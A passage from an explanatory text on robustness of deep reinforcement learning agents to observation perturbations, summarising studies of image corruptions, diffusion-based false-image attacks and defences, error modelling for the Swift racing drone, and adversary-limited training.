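| Walker2d | 4156 / 2722 | 6319 / 5803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6032 / 4269 | 7095 / 4411 |
| Ant | 5596 / 3164 | 5769 / 4312 |

The gain on Walker2d probably doesn't come from selection alone. Ordinary PPO agents earned only 3895 to 4620 there in the tests described earlier, so the set seems to contain an unusually good Walker2d agent.

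The main practical obstacle is that the agent needs its true reward after each episode, which may be impossible to obtain if it measures its own progress with the perturbed sensor. It also has to survive the episodes in which it tries unsuitable policies. That is easy in a simulator, but the robot at the river may not be able to try again after a failure.

### Blur, brightness and shifted viewpoints

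Ordinary changes to a camera image can exceed a pixel budget without hiding anything important. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested changes that require no knowledge of the policy: brightness and contrast, blur, compression artefacts, a rotation of a few degrees, a shift of one or two pixels, and a slight change of perspective. The measure of damage was

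impact = (score without the change − score with it) / (score without the change − minimum score)

so 0 means no loss and 1 means total failure. On Pong, every one of these changes had an impact of at least 0.96 on an ordinary agent.

Korkmaz then compared ordinary agents with agents trained by RADIAL or by SA-DDQN, a version of Zhang and colleagues' smoothing method. In the most striking result, brightening every pixel by between 3.1 and 20 made an adversarially trained agent fail almost completely but hardly affected the ordinary one. If pixels run from 0 to 255, as the other settings suggest, this change is 3 to 20 times the usual training budget. But the ordinary agent hadn't trained on brighter images either, so the size of the change alone can't explain why the adversarially trained agent did worse.

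Korkmaz concludes that ordinary training produces more robust agents across a wide range of such changes, but the comparison at fixed settings barely supports this. Nearly every impact was close to 1 for all three types of agent, because the changes had been chosen to defeat ordinary agents. The clearest difference favoured smoothing. Blur on BankHeist had an impact of 0.003 on SA-DDQN and 0.983 on the ordinary agent.

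A later retest, in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, also had mixed results. The table gives the game scores, where DMBP is Yang and Xu's diffusion denoiser.

| Change | Pong: DQN | Pong: SA-DQN | Pong: DMBP | Freeway: DQN | Freeway: SA-DQN | Freeway: DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 27.2 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 20 | 18 | 27 | 33.2 |
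| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | −18 | 14.6 | 26.6 | 21 | 27.6 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | −21 | −21 | 17.8 | 26 | 24 | 27.2 |

SA-DQN did better than DQN under brightness changes and blur, but worse under rotation and shift on Freeway. Robustness to small pixel changes probably doesn't predict robustness to these other changes, and may occasionally make an agent more fragile.

Korkmaz suggests that adversarial perturbations mostly add fine detail to an image, so training against them may leave the agent more sensitive to broad changes such as brightness. Measurements of the images show that the two kinds of change affect different levels of detail, but no experiment tests whether this difference causes the failures.

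The denoiser recovered most of the lost score on Pong even though it had trained only on clean images. After further training on randomly rotated and shifted images, it also handled larger changes, with scores of 20 under a 3-degree rotation and 18.8 under a shift of up to two pixels. A slightly rotated screen still shows where the ball is, so almost all of the loss is mismatch loss, which training can recover.

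### Realistic images of the wrong state

The same November 2025 paper presents SHIFT, an attack that uses a diffusion model to produce false images realistic enough to get past purification. Two of the paper's authors, Sun and Zheng, had designed DP-DQN, one of the defences SHIFT defeats.

The diffusion model learns from unattacked play to generate plausible next screens. During the attack, other networks steer it towards realistic images that lead the agent to choose a bad action. One version of the attack changes a detail of the true scene, such as removing a pedestrian from a crosswalk. The other shows an imaginary sequence of events, in which the car may already have passed the crosswalk.

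The table shows average scores over ten episodes with an attack at every step. The driving task is a simulated city.

| Agent | Pong: altered scene | Pong: imaginary sequence | Freeway: altered scene | Freeway: imaginary sequence | Driving: altered scene | Driving: imaginary sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
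| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | −21.0 | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −21.0 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

Without an attack, DQN scored 21.0 on Pong, 34.1 on Freeway and 40.3 on the driving task. The Freeway scores are worse than they look, because an agent that always moves forward earns about 21 points. Under the imaginary sequence, DP-DQN scored less than that.

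A defence can work well against one attack but poorly against another. In a highway driving task, a PPO agent scored 23.3 without an attack and 2.7 under the MAD attack. The denoiser raised the score under MAD to 16.8, but under the altered-scene attack it raised the score only from 2.0 to 4.4.

Attacking only a quarter of the steps was often enough to harm the agent. On Pong, the agent with the denoiser still scored −9.8 against altered scenes and −20.2 against imaginary sequences. But the second score doesn't measure the effect of rare attacks, because the agent keeps seeing the imaginary sequence instead of the true screen between attacks.

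The attack assumes an adversary who sees every true state and has access to the agent's policy and defences. The researchers didn't test GRAD or PROTECTED because they thought training them on images would take too much compute.

Automatic detectors also missed the false images. A classifier that recognised at least 95 percent of ordinary diffusion-generated screens flagged fewer than 5 percent of those from the attack. But an attack that makes an object suddenly disappear produces images that don't fit with earlier ones, and a single true observation is enough to expose an attack that shows an imaginary sequence. A second sensor that the attacker can't reach might therefore help more than further training on the camera images.

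If the agent has no such sensor, much of the loss may be unavoidable. When an image and everything the agent observed before it are consistent with an empty road, no policy can detect a pedestrian who is there. The agent can only drive as if any road that looks empty might have a pedestrian on it.

### Fitting the perturbation model to real flights

Robot builders can measure errors when they come from sensors rather than an attacker. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, measured these errors for Swift, a drone that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

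Swift estimates its position, velocity and orientation from a camera and motion sensors, then corrects the estimate with a Kalman filter when it detects a racing gate. At high speed, images blur and the estimate drifts. The researchers matched these errors in five steps:

1. They trained a policy in simulation on true states.
2. They flew the real drone with that policy, using an external motion-capture system to supply nearly exact states. The drone also recorded its own estimates.
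3. They subtracted the exact states from the estimates to obtain the errors. Three flights, about 50 seconds in total, provided enough data.
4. They fitted a Gaussian process to each of nine error values. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves, so it can generate new error patterns that resemble the recorded ones and change smoothly over time.
5. They trained the policy further in simulation with these errors added, along with corrections to the simulated physics.

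Only the policy trained on estimates with realistic errors. Its critic also received the exact position, orientation and velocity.

Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift in simulation with three alternatives: a policy trained on true states, a policy trained with randomised observations and physics, and a controller that follows a precomputed fastest path. All of them completed the track with true states and simple physics. With the measured observation errors, Swift still succeeded, but none of the alternatives finished a lap. The alternatives got further when they had the same error model, but only Swift completed the track reliably.

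This is strong evidence that training on the right errors matters, and that random errors are not always a substitute. However, the simulated test drew its errors from the same model Swift had trained on, so it can't show whether that model is accurate. The real races are better evidence of its accuracy, but they don't include a version of Swift without this step.

The errors also depend on how the drone flies, and the first recordings came from a policy that was using motion capture. So the researchers recorded errors again while Swift flew on its own sensors, then retrained it. Retraining changed its lap time in simulation by only about 0.02 seconds, so one round of fitting was enough on this track. The fitted model applies only to that drone, track and lighting, and Swift can fail if the track's appearance changes.

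An alternative is to vary the simulated images so widely that real ones fall within their range. *Deep Drone Racing* (2019) reports that a perception network trained only on simple simulated images raced on real tracks about as well as one trained on real data. So random variation can work when it covers the relevant differences, although the randomised policy in the Swift comparison failed.

A newer drone estimates some of the unknown conditions while it flies. In *SkyDreamer*, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that turns rough outlines of the gates, rotation rates and propeller speeds directly into motor commands. During training, its internal model learns to recover the true state, the camera's angle and properties of the drone from past observations. In flight, the policy makes these estimates using only the drone's own sensors, so it can adapt to a camera knocked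 out of position by a crash or to motors that weaken as the battery drains. The drone reached 21 metres per second in real flights.

### What can be matched when the attacker adapts?

Recorded errors do not reliably predict the perturbations of an attacker who changes strategy. Training can still reflect the attacker's limits, such as which sensors they can alter, by how much and how quickly. An equilibrium policy for a game with those limits guarantees a minimum average return against every attacker who stays within them. In practice, training may not find the equilibrium, so developers also need to test the complete agent against new adversaries.

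The limits on perturbations are difficult to set. Limits that are too narrow exclude some realistic false images, but if they allow any realistic image, the best policy may be to ignore the camera, as with an agent that always moves forward in Freeway.

Choosing policies during deployment avoids some of this caution, but an attacker can exploit the time the agent takes to switch. Suppose the robot at the river faces no interference for hundreds of episodes and learns to take the narrow bridge. If an attacker then starts to interfere, the robot's average return falls from 10 to 2 until it switches to the wide bridge.

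Liu and colleagues tested adversaries that switched on and off, and PROTECTED averaged more reward on Ant than agents with a single policy. Its guarantee is weaker than this result suggests, because it is only relative to the best single policy. If attacks occur in every second episode, always taking the narrow bridge and always taking the wide bridge both average 6. An agent that knew when to expect an attack would average 8, but the guarantee covers no more than 6. It also applies only to the average over many episodes, so it gives little protection if a single fall destroys the robot.
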